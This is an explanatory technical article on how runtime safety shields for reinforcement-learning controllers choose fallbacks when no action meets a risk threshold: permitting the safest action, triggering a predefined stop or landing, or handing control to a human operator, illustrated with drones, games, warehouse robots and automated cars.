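# Fallback actions for safety shields: the safest action, a stop, or handing control to a human

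## What a safety shield is and when it needs a fallback

A safety shield checks a controller's actions while the machine is running and prevents those it classes as unsafe. Engineers use shields mainly with learned controllers, because nobody can tell from inspecting a trained neural network what it will do in every situation. They usually train these controllers with reinforcement learning. The controller, or agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. A designer can deduct reward for a crash, but the agent has to crash before it can learn from the deduction, and even a trained agent can pick a bad action.

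A shield checks the actions a learning system chooses, without changing how the system learns. It needs a model of the surroundings and an exact statement of what must not happen, and it lets through any action that passes the check. Sometimes no action passes, or the shield cannot determine which actions would pass because a sensor has failed or the surroundings no longer behave as the model assumes. The machine must still do something, and what it does in these cases is its fallback.

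An older design, the Simplex architecture, is built around a fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller that typically halts the machine or runs it by classical control methods, and a monitor that selects which controller to use. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running.

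Shields originated in research on automatically constructing programs from logical specifications. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) used them to correct wrong outputs from hardware designs too complex to verify as a whole. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) applied shields to learning agents, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) extended them to settings where some risk is unavoidable. Terminology still varies between fields. For example, *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses "runtime shielding" for a filter on single actions and "runtime assurance" for the Simplex-like pairing of an uncertified controller with a verified one.

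### A delivery drone in wind

The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains shielding with a drone that delivers a package among buildings. The map is a grid of square cells. The state is the cell the drone occupies, and the actions are to fly north, east, south or west. Wind makes the result of an action uncertain. For example, in cell 4A, with the wind from the southwest, an order to fly north takes the drone to cell 4B with probability p. With probability 1 − p, the wind pushes it into cell 5B, which is a building.

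A Markov decision process is a complete table of this kind. It lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every next state after every action. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the drone got there.

The shield's table can leave out anything that doesn't affect whether the drone hits a wall, such as the temperature or the delivery address. It must include the drone's position, so at every step software has to turn sensor readings into a cell of the map. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a programming library for building shields, but in most applications users have to write the code for this step themselves. The shield then looks up the cell that code returns, even if it is the wrong one.

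### Pre-shields and post-shields

At each step, a pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action after the agent has chosen it, passing on a safe action unchanged and replacing an unsafe one. If there is a building immediately to the east, a pre-shield leaves "east" off the list, whereas a post-shield lets the agent choose "east" but sends a safe action, such as "north", to the motors instead.

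Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-shields work with any algorithm, and also with a finished controller that won't be retrained. But they can disturb learning, because when the shield replaces an action, the agent receives the reward for an action it did not choose. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by having the agent rank its actions, so that the shield can run the highest-ranked safe one.

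A post-shield normally replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. This is not yet a fallback, although Pranger and Könighofer call the function that picks the replacement a "fallback function". A fallback is needed when the list of permitted actions is empty. An empty list is easy to notice in a pre-shield but can go unnoticed in a post-shield. If the fixed replacement is to brake, the drone brakes whether or not any safe action remains. If the log records only "shield intervened", an investigator can't tell from it whether braking was safe or was used because no safe action remained.

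### Absolute and quantitative safety

A shield offers absolute safety if no behaviour of the environment can cause a violation. To compute one, the designer ignores the probabilities and assumes the worst possible wind at every step. The algorithm first marks the cells that contain buildings. It then marks every cell from which the wind can push the drone into a marked cell no matter what the drone does, and repeats this step until it finds no new cells. The unmarked cells form the safe region, also called the winning region in game theory.

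In the map fragment that Könighofer and colleagues (2025) work through, a shield cannot guarantee the drone's safety from cell 4A. The drone can move only north or east from there, and after either move the wind can blow it into building 5B. The cell is unsafe even if the wind rarely does this. Further rounds of the algorithm mark cells from which a crash is two or three steps away, so a shield intervenes early. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

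From every cell in the safe region, at least one action keeps the drone inside, whatever the wind does. Alshiekh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their shields, that the list of permitted actions is never empty. So an absolute shield that starts in the safe region, in a world that matches its model, never needs a fallback. But such a shield is extremely cautious. If another aircraft may fly erratically, or a sensor may fail at any moment, a worst-case analysis can leave a safe region that is empty or too small to be useful.

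Quantitative safety accepts a small probability of violation. For each action, the shield computes a risk value, which is the probability that the drone will reach an unsafe state within a set number of steps if it takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if its risk value is no higher than a threshold, and the safe region now consists of all states with at least one permitted action. The number of steps is usually finite because even a very unlikely gust will arrive given unlimited time, so the long-run probability of a violation is often one, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* points out. Designers may set the number by the length of the mission, the life of the battery or the time a safety procedure takes.

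Könighofer and colleagues (2025) show how the tolerance trades caution against usefulness in a simulated drone. The wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell, the shields looked 20 steps ahead, and the thresholds were 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 took the gap but kept slightly further from the walls, and they learned faster and earned more reward than either of the others. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The simulation is a small grid world, and the sizes of the effects will not carry over to a real drone.

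The threshold limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole flight. A drone may take a risk of 0.05 at one step and again at the next, so the total can climb well past 0.05. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can both keep the total risk under a limit and leave alone every policy that would have met the limit unaided. In their counterexample, a system enters one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a harmless action and a disastrous one. The limit is 0.5. A policy that picks disaster in only one of the states just meets the limit, while a policy that picks it in both always fails. Because the shield has information only about the state the system reached, it can't rule out the policy that always fails without also interfering with one that was acceptable.

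### How the drone ends up outside the safe region

A quantitative shield needs a fallback even when it works as designed, because an action it permits can lead, by bad luck, to a state where no action meets the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and a drone wants to fly north along a wall. With probability 0.95 it reaches open air, where it can certainly avoid every building. With probability 0.05 a gust carries it into a courtyard, where even the best action leaves a 0.8 probability of a crash. The risk value of flying north is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the shield permits it. But if the drone ends up in the courtyard, every action there is far above the threshold. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a rule for such states.

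The model may also be wrong. If it lists a dangerous cell as harmless, the shield does nothing to keep the drone out. The algorithm by Alshiekh and colleagues counts any behaviour that contradicts the model as a win for the shield, which is reasonable because a shield only has to work in worlds that fit its assumptions. In their worked example, all such behaviour leads to a single state in which the shield can no longer lose, so the shield permits every action from then on unless the designer adds a fallback that reacts to the mismatch.

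Updating the model while the system runs helps only up to a point. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), discusses a method that estimates the size of disturbances as they occur and adjusts the limits to match, so that the system need not always prepare for large ones. If the disturbances suddenly increase, the system is unsafe until the estimate has risen to match.

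A sensor fault can endanger the drone without emptying the list of permitted actions. If the position reading is off by one cell, the shield looks up the permissions for the wrong place and may find every action permitted while the drone drifts towards a wall. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) explicitly excludes sensor blind spots, unmodelled payloads and non-rigid obstacles from its shield's guarantees, and a delivery drone could encounter all three in one afternoon. In such cases the fallback cannot rely on an empty list to trigger it and needs a separate trigger, such as a comparison between where the model expected the drone to be and where it is.

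Finally, the requirement may be impossible for any action to meet. If the threshold is 0.01 and the safest action in some windy street carries a risk of 0.02, the list of allowed actions is empty even in ordinary weather with every component working. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a case where, strictly, no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) advise relaxing the requirement where possible.

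A shield may be unable to meet a requirement on how soon it returns control, just as it may be unable to meet one on crash risk. In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019) studied a surveillance drone under a human operator and an automatic planner. They wanted a shield that would return control within a fixed number of steps after each correction, but found that none could exist. The drone had to leave a restricted zone within two time steps, so the shield sent it to a different waypoint. The planner kept issuing orders as if the drone had stayed, so its next order did not fit the drone's real position and the shield had to correct that one too, possibly forever. They settled for a shield that always enforces the safety rules and returns control as soon as the planner's orders make it possible.

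### The available fallbacks

Könighofer and colleagues (2025) say that the designer must define a fallback strategy for states outside the safe region, such as permitting only the safest possible action or triggering a predefined action like braking or landing.

Cell 4A illustrates the safest action. Flying east from there is certain to end in a building, since 5A and 5B are both buildings, while flying north gives the drone at least a chance of reaching 4B. A shield that permits only the safest action therefore sends it north. Pranger and Könighofer build this rule into their pre-shields, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also permits actions whose risk is close to the lowest. The rule needs almost no extra computation, because the shield has already computed the risk values, but any error in those values affects the choice of action.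 If the drone is in 3A and the shield has placed it in 4A, the shield chooses the safest action for 4A.

A predefined action doesn't have to be ranked against others, so the shield can still use it when it can no longer evaluate anything. But someone has to check beforehand that the action will be available and harmless where the drone will need it. Landing is a poor choice above a busy road, and hovering next to a wall in a gale may only postpone the crash. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize shields made of simple if-then checks because they can only replace an unsafe action with a default one, which is not always available.

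The remaining option, which the 2025 review does not mention, is to hand control to a human. Zhong and colleagues use it as the last resort when no action is admissible. The robot makes a safe stop, backs up to a recent state in which it still had admissible actions, and searches again for a plan. Only then does it ask a human to drive it remotely. They ran their closed-loop tests in a simulator, so we learn little from them about how a real operator would cope with the request. Humphrey and colleagues cite an earlier controller, by Li and colleagues, that watches for trouble ahead and calls the operator early enough for the person to respond. They also give a reason not to assume that the operator will act safely. In their own system, the shield also has to correct the operator's orders, since a tired or overloaded operator may forget a safety rule or misjudge how the planner will carry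 out a command.

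## Setting the risk threshold and permitting only the safest action

To fall back on the safest action, a shield needs a risk value for every action. These values also determine when the fallback starts. The rule that turns them into a list of permitted actions affects how often that list is empty.

### Computing the risk value

The calculation works backwards from the end of the horizon, which is the number of steps the shield looks ahead. Let V(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s with h steps left. In an unsafe state, V is 1. In every other state, V is 0 when no steps are left. Two equations give the remaining values:

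R(s, a, h) = the sum, over all possible next states s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, h − 1)

V(s, h) = the smallest R(s, a, h) among the actions a available in s

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R(s, a, h) is the risk value of action a. The shield computes V for one remaining step, uses the results to compute it for two, and continues up to the full horizon.

Suppose the drone is in cell 4A of its map with one step left, and there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes it off course. Flying east has a risk value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1, because both cells it could reach are buildings. Flying north has a risk value of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which is the smaller of the two and therefore V for cell 4A. If the drone is instead in cell 3A with two steps left, and cells 3B and 4B are harmless for one more step, flying east leads to 4A with probability 0.95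 and to 4B otherwise, for a risk value of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Flying north leads to 3B or 4B and has a risk value of 0. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which sets out these equations for the map, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps. The number of states can still be enormous.

A controller trained to earn reward may act less safely after this step than the risk value assumes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* considers the opposite assumption, that every later choice is the worst one available. A limit on the risk calculated this way would hold whatever the controller did next, but it could leave more states without a permitted action and restrict the controller too much. The shields below mostly use the more optimistic risk value.

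### Absolute and relative thresholds

The fixed threshold from the previous section is an absolute threshold, λ. If every action has a risk value above λ, the shield permits none of them.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* sets the risk threshold relative to the safest available action. The shield permits an action if δ times its risk is at most the lowest risk available, where δ is between 0 and 1. A δ of 0.5 therefore permits any action with up to twice the lowest risk. The safest action is always permitted, because multiplying its risk by δ cannot raise it, so the agent always has at least one action to take. The shield blocks nothing at δ = 0 and permits only the safest action, along with any that tie with it, at δ = 1.

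The table applies these rules to a delivery robot at two crossings, using invented risk values. It also includes a rule that allows a fixed margin above the lowest risk and a rule that combines λ with the safest action.

| Rule | Busy crossing: wait 0.08, left 0.12, ahead 0.30 | Quiet crossing: wait 0.001, left 0.004, ahead 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.05 | nothing | wait, left, ahead |
| δ = 0.5 | wait, left | wait |
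| δ = 1 | wait | wait |
| Within 0.05 of the lowest risk | wait, left | wait, left, ahead |
| λ = 0.05, or the safest action if nothing passes | wait | wait, left, ahead |

With δ = 0.5, the robot may take a 12% risk at the busy crossing but not a 0.4% risk at the quiet one, because 0.4% is four times the lowest risk there. If the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has some risk, for any δ above 0. In tests by Heck and colleagues, risk-free behaviour was possible in every benchmark, so the relative shield acted like one that tolerates no risk, whatever the value of δ. In many of their models, the fixed margin either allowed every action or also acted like the shield that tolerates no risk.

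The rule in the last row avoids both problems. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) applies λ wherever some action meets it and otherwise switches to δ = 1. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a slightly looser fallback that permits every action within a margin κ of the safest. Most of its tests use a threshold of 0.05 and a κ of 0.01. The margin leaves the controller some choice between actions that are almost equally safe, but it can add up to 0.01 to the risk at every step where the fallback applies.

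δ has different meanings in these papers, so settings copied from one to another need to be checked against the definition. If δ is a ratio, a value of 0.1 permits actions with up to ten times the lowest risk, and raising it makes the shield stricter. Raising δ makes the shield looser if it is a margin, where 0.1 permits risk up to the lowest risk plus 0.1. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, δ is the probability that a statistical estimate is wrong, and θ is the absolute threshold. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the absolute threshold ε.

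### Why the risks add up

All these rules assess one decision at a time, so the risks they permit can add up to more than the limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a system whose probability of failure within four steps must be at most 0.1. The system can meet this limit if it takes a risky action, B, no more than once. But the shield permits B at every step, because the controller could take B now and act safely afterwards. If each use of B carries a 0.1 risk of failure, four uses give a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

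The review accepts this accumulating risk, though it discusses two ways to prevent it. The shield could record whether the controller has already taken B, but such shields tend to be cautious and hard to compute, and they restrict the controller for past risks even when nothing went wrong. The shield could also never permit B, but as a general policy this leads to states where the shield blocks every action even though safe behaviour exists.

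A designer can still calculate a rough upper limit on the total probability of failure. An action's risk value is at least as high as the probability of failure on the next step, so the total after N permitted actions is at most N × λ. With λ = 0.05, this limit reaches 1 after 20 decisions and is useless. In the review's drone demonstration, we can therefore use the thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 to compare how strict the shields are, but not to predict how often the drone will crash on a long flight. To keep the total below 0.05 over 1,000 decisions, λ would have to be 0.00005. The calculation also leaves out decisions where no action met the threshold, which become more common as λ is lowered.

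### Shields that limit the total risk

Heck and colleagues design shields that keep the probability of failure over a whole run below a chosen limit. They also prove that any such shield must interfere with at least one acceptable policy.

Their optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk a controller has taken. At each step, it subtracts the lowest available risk from the risk of the controller's choice and weights the difference by the probability of reaching that step. In one of their examples, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, which leaves a budget of 0.1. A controller that tosses a coin to choose between a safe and a risky action uses 0.045 of this budget, so the shield lets it continue. Once the budget is gone, the shield permits only the safest actions. However, the shield counts only the risk taken in this run and assumes that the controller would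 have acted safely had events gone differently, so the overall risk can still exceed the limit.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the controller would have acted as dangerously as possible. In the same example, the worst behaviour fails with probability 0.271, so the controller must show at least 0.071 of extra caution before the shield lets it take any risk. The coin toss provides only 0.0405, so the shield blocks it. This design guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in the tests it was too cautious to be of much use.

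Between these extremes, Heck and colleagues build shields from records of what controllers have tried to do. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then goes through the recorded decisions one by one and calculates the worst total risk that could result from permitting each along with those already accepted. If the total stays under the limit, it accepts the decision. The order matters because accepting a risky but unimportant decision early can prevent the shield from accepting a useful one later.

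The shield can also build this record while in use. It then blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next run onwards. Updating the shield during a run would be quicker, but Heck and colleagues prove that this can let unsafe policies through. Their two-state counterexample from the previous section helps explain why. The limit allows the disastrous action in only one of the two states, but a shield that decides after the state is known would permit it in whichever state came up. Over several runs, it would permit the action in both states, exceeding the limit.

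In one test, a drone controller trained only for reward crashed with probability 0.24 without a shield, above the limit of 0.2. A shield that allowed no avoidable risk permitted 21% of the controller's choices. The fixed-margin shield permitted all of them, so the crash probability stayed at 0.24. The shield built from records permitted 66% and lowered the crash probability to 0.200, and the version that learned during use permitted 54% and lowered it to about 0.16. The shield built from records still blocked about 14% of a cautious controller's choices, even though that controller's crash probability without a shield was 0.014, far below the limit.

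These shields need more computing power than a simple threshold. In the tests, simple shields answered roughly 2,200 to 3,000 queries per second, while the version that learned during use answered 700 to 1,800. On one drone model, the learning version needed about 430 megabytes of extra memory, compared with less than 2 for the simple shields. The shield built from records needed up to 40,000 construction steps in most cases to come close to its final performance. These requirements are modest for an ordinary computer but may be too high for a small flight controller.

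All of these designs fall back on the safest actions when they block a choice. The guarantee holds only if the model is correct and the lowest achievable risk at the start is within the limit. For example, a drone that takes off into a storm may exceed the limit whatever it does next.

### How the safest action can lead into a trap

The safest action is safest only within the shield's horizon. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* tested its shield on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. The researchers first used small mazes to learn how the ghosts tend to move, then built a relative shield with a horizon of 10 steps and used it on a simple learning agent over 300 training games.

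With one ghost in a small maze, the agent won 4% of its games without the shield and 84% with it. With two ghosts, the win rate rose from 4% to 40%, and with three, from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games either way. The mazes grew with the number of ghosts, and their size also added to the difficulty. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, which suggests the agent survived longer and collected more dots before a ghost caught it.

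The researchers explain that, against three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid encirclement long enough to finish the game. Suppose the ghosts are closing in on every exit but cannot reach the player for another 12 steps. Every direction has a risk value of 0, so all tie for safest and the shield permits them all. Two steps later the danger comes within the ten-step horizon, but the risk values might now be 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The shield permits only the 0.7 action, and no setting of δ can bring back the escape route the player passed earlier. A better agent might have learned to avoid the trap by itself, but this one considered only the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was about to catch it.

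The same rule worked well against a single opponent in a two-player version of the game Snake, where each player steers a growing snake and loses by running into the other. At each crossing, Könighofer and colleagues' shield looked 15 steps ahead and permitted only the safest corridors. The agent never lost through a collision during training, and it won 96 of 100 games afterwards with the shield still on, compared with 54 for an agent trained without a shield. The researchers later had four trained agents play 1,000 games each, with λ = 0.01 and the safest action as the fallback. Each agent won between 906 and 925 games, and none of the losses came from collisions.

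A shield's horizon, the number of steps ahead over which it assesses risk, should depend on how long a decision can commit the machine. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests an agent that chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but risks slipping into an unsafe state. With horizons of 6 to 75 steps, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of runs. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it was never unsafe, though its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. The researchers designed this task to show deferred risk. In their simulation of one aircraft avoiding another, the horizon made almost no difference.

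Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between one decision and the next. The Pac-Man results suggest treating that as a minimum. But longer horizons let model errors build up and require more computing. The largest Pac-Man shield took about six hours to compute on one processor core, even though the researchers calculated the risk from each ghost separately and ignored ghosts too far away to matter.

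Restricting the shield to the most dangerous places saves some of this work. In a second experiment, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* simulated forklifts sharing narrow warehouse corridors and shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The learning forklift completed its deliveries without a collision in 16% of runs with no shield, 31% with two shielded crossings and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

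### When the safest action is to wait

With δ = 1, the robot at the busy crossing keeps waiting for as long as the traffic stays the same, because waiting is its safest action. So it doesn't deliver its package, and waiting there still carries a risk.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* addresses this problem with iterative weakening. If the controller stops making progress, the shield lowers δ a little to permit more actions, then restores the original value once progress resumes. It can change δ immediately because it has already stored the risk values. Suppose the robot's shield lowers δ in steps of 0.1. At 0.7, the limit is 0.08 / 0.7, or about 0.114, which still blocks the left turn because its risk is 0.12. At 0.6, the limit rises to about 0.133 and the robot may turn left. The Pac-Man shields used iterative weakening, so the win rates above include its effect.

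A weakness of this method is that it raises the risk limit when the robot makes no progress, even if the danger has not changed. If the robot stays stuck until δ reaches 0.2, the limit rises to 0.4 and the shield lets it drive straight ahead at a risk of 0.30. A designer should therefore set a minimum δ or a maximum permitted risk, and decide what the robot does on reaching that bound, such as carrying out a predefined manoeuvre or calling a person.

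An absolute threshold can also make an agent stall. In the Snake experiments, a shield with λ = 0.01 kept the agent away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave its opponent time to eat its own apples and win. Agents trained with that threshold scored slightly lower than one trained with λ = 0.5.

### Risk values estimated from data

So far the shield has known the probability of every outcome. In practice, someone has to estimate these probabilities, and the number of observations limits how precise they can be. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* computes a shield from a fixed set of records. It assumes that the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. For each outcome, it calculates a range around the observed frequency, using a statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality:

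margin = √( ln(2 / e) / (2N) )

N is the number of times the action appears in the records, and e is the permitted probability that the range misses the true value. If the designer accepts a 10% chance of any error in a model with 100 possible outcomes, e is 0.001 for each outcome. The margin is then about 0.19 with 100 observations and about 0.019 with 10,000.

The shield then uses the worst probabilities within these ranges. Suppose an action could cause a crash on the next step but never has in the records. With λ = 0.05, the shield blocks that action until the records contain about 1,520 uses without a crash. The paper proves that, with at least the chosen level of confidence, every action the shield permits meets the threshold. The proof requires every state to have at least one such action. Where there is none, the shield permits the action closest to the threshold and any others within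 a margin κ of it, and the proof no longer applies.

Sparse data therefore triggers the fallback and also makes its choice less reliable. For example, action A might have an estimated risk of 0.02 with an upper bound of 0.20, while action B has an estimated risk of 0.10 with an upper bound of 0.12. A shield that compares upper bounds picks B, mainly because the records contain more examples of it. That may be sensible for a single decision, but the machine then gathers still more data about B and none about A.

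*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports this effect in the aircraft simulation. The paper's shield learns its probabilities while the agent explores. The other aircraft changed altitude at random, so its behaviour took a lot of data to learn, and the shield used its fallback most of the time. Familiar states looked safer than unfamiliar ones, and the shield kept the agent on an imperfect route it had found early. The final policy was unsafe in about 8% of runs, above the 5% threshold. In the other four simulations, most versions of the shield seldom needed the fallback after one or two updates.

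Shields computed from records can still help considerably. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* repeated each of its experiments 1,000 times. In its own small Pac-Man maze, with two randomly moving ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a higher average score than the unshielded runs as a whole. In a set of randomly generated problems where many actions could eventually lead to a trap, the shielded policies did less well when data was scarce, and their average reward started slightly below zero.

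### Waiting for the calculation to finish

A shield can calculate risk values in advance and store them, or calculate them while the machine is running. Könighofer and colleagues calculate them while the machine is running, which suits places that are too large or change too often for a complete table. For example, while a service robot drives down a corridor, the shield calculates the risks at the next junction based on everywhere the other robots might be by then.

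The method has no upper limit on computing time. In Snake, each of the 200 calculations the researchers timed took less than a second with horizons of up to 17 steps. With 20 steps, the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about three. With almost 30, the average was more than ten seconds. The researchers therefore recommend the method only where the machine can do something else acceptable, such as wait, if it reaches a junction before the result is ready. They also advise that the average time between decisions should be longer than the average calculation time, but even then a slow calculation can finish too late.

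A warehouse robot can usually stop at a junction. A drone in gusty wind or a car in moving traffic may not be able to wait safely, and the shield cannot rely on an unfinished calculation to tell whether waiting is safe. If an early calculation gives an action a risk value of 0, the robot can take that action without waiting for an update. Later movements by the other machines cannot change the value, because the calculation has already covered them all. If no action has a risk value of 0, the designer needs a timer and an action checked in advance.

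## Choosing a stop or another predefined action

If braking is among the actions in the shield's model, the safest-action rule already ranks it with the others. The delivery robot at the busy crossing waits because waiting has the lowest risk value there, so a separate instruction to stop would change nothing. When another action has a lower risk value than stopping, a fixed instruction to stop would make the robot take more risk than necessary, at least according to the model. A predefined action is therefore useful mainly when the ranking is unreliable or missing.

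The ranking is unreliable when the model or its input is wrong, for example, when the drone's position reading is off by one cell. There is no ranking when the computer crashes or the calculation takes too long.

A predefined action can also help when the model is correct but reaching safety takes many steps. Suppose a drone has enough battery for 25 more steps, needs 20 steps to land, and has a shield that looks 10 steps ahead. Descending between buildings carries a slight risk, while hovering carries none within the next 10 steps. The safest-action rule therefore keeps the drone hovering, and after six steps it no longer has enough battery to land. A predefined landing that starts in time and runs to the end prevents this without the extra computation that a longer horizon would require.

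### The formula for a default policy

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write a shield with a predefined fallback as a formula with two cases:

π_S(a | s) = π(a | s) × S(s, a) / Z, if the shield classes at least one action in state s as safe

π_S(a | s) = π_default(a | s), if it classes none as safe

π(a | s) is the probability that the controller chooses action a in state s. S(s, a) is 1 if the shield classes the action as safe and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the sum of π(a | s) × S(s, a) over all actions, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. π_default is the default policy, which carries out the fallback.

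Suppose the drone's controller would fly north with probability 0.6, east with 0.3 and west with 0.1. If the shield blocks north, the remaining probabilities sum to Z = 0.4, so the drone flies east with probability 0.75 and west with 0.25. If the shield blocks all three, the default policy takes over and might land the drone with probability 1.

A programmer has to handle two situations that the formula doesn't cover. First, Z can be 0 even when safe actions exist, because the controller may give them all a probability of 0. The program then divides by zero unless it has another way to pick a safe action. Second, S(s, a) may have no value because the calculation hasn't finished or a sensor has stopped sending data. If the program sets S to 0 for every action that the shield has not cleared by a deadline, the default policy takes over in this situation too.

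Shperberg and colleagues point out that the method assumes an accurate shield, since an inaccurate one can discard safe actions. Their own shield is a table of actions that have already led to a catastrophe, which a whole fleet can share so that no machine repeats another's mistake. To save memory, they suggest storing the table in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a recorded action but sometimes flags a harmless one. With an error rate of 1%, this hardly matters in a state with ten safe actions. But in a state with only one safe action left, there is a 1% chance that the filter blocks it and starts the fallback unnecessarily.

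In some states no default policy can help. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states in which both available actions lead to the next state, and the last state is a disaster. The mistake was entering the chain, so the fallback had to start before then.

### How to choose the action

The choice starts with the hazard, meaning what could hurt someone. Knowing the fault isn't enough, because a failed camera calls for different actions on a motorway and in a car park. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) works through an example in which an automated car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. A parked van hides two pedestrians from the car, and traffic is coming the other way. The accident to prevent is the death of a pedestrian, and the hazards derived from it are that the car doesn't react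 to pedestrians, approaches the crossing too fast, or fails to stop when someone is there.

Their safety goal is to approach the crossing at an adequate speed. They leave "adequate" vague on purpose, because weather, distances and other people's intentions vary too much to fix a number in advance, so the software has to work out the speed while driving. A car that can't see behind the van should therefore slow down, but it has no reason to stop well before the crossing.

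Some hazards arise without any component failing. Bagschik and colleagues had earlier analysed an unmanned vehicle that follows a working vehicle along the hard shoulder of a motorway to protect it. They found cases where someone could have switched on the unmanned mode where it was forbidden, because the workers' responsibilities were unclear. A fallback triggered only by broken components would not have started in these cases.

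After naming the hazard, the designer looks for a state that stays safe if the machine does nothing more. A useful test is to imagine that the computer switches off in that state and ask what could happen in the next hour. A parked robot with its brakes on passes this test, but a hovering drone would fall. Bagschik and colleagues use a broader definition by Reschka and Maurer, under which a vehicle is in a safe state while it drives within its functional limits at a safe speed and distance. Under that definition, driving on slowly can be a fallback. But the car needs working sensors, brakes and steering for as long as it drives, so the designer must also decide what happens if one fails.

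The designer then lists everything the machine needs to reach the chosen state. Becker and others, cited by Bagschik and colleagues, point out that a vehicle must detect the fault and then move to the safe state, and that it needs a spare for every component this depends on, including its internal communication network. Zhong and colleagues apply the same idea to computing. Their robot can offload its slow predictions to a nearby server, but the shield and the braking controller run on the robot, where a shield check takes 14 milliseconds. With the server, 0.4% of decisions took longer than the 300 milliseconds allowed, so a stop command that had to come from the server could be late in those cases.

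Finally, the designer ranks the alternatives. Suppose a car can drive slowly to a lay-by, pull onto the hard shoulder, make a controlled stop in its lane, or just apply the brakes. Each option needs less equipment than the one before it and usually leaves the car in a worse place. The car should take the first option whose equipment all still works. If it has lost the sensors on its right-hand side, for example, it can't check whether the hard shoulder is clear, so it stops in its lane.

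### Predefined actions in different machines

The table compares typical fallbacks in five kinds of machine. How long the result stays safe varies more than the actions do.

| Machine | Predefined action | What must still work | How long the result stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot arm | Stop | Brakes; for a controlled stop, also motor power and the motion controller | Indefinitely, unless the arm is trapping someone or restarts |
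| Drone | Hover, return to the launch point, or land | Motors; for hovering in place and returning, also a position reading | Hovering, until the battery runs low; on the ground, as long as the landing place is safe |
| Fighter aircraft | Roll level and pull up | Navigation, terrain map and flight controls | Until the pilot has to steer again |
| Insulin pump | Return to a preset rate | Pump, insulin supply and a rate that suits the patient | Often hours, but less if the patient's needs change |
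| Automated car | Slow down, pull over and stop | Brakes; for pulling over, also steering and a view of the roadside | Depends on the traffic and the stopping place |

Even an industrial robot arm, the simplest case, can stop in several ways. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to its motors immediately. In category 1, it uses motor power to make a controlled stop and cuts the power once it has stopped. In category 2, it makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

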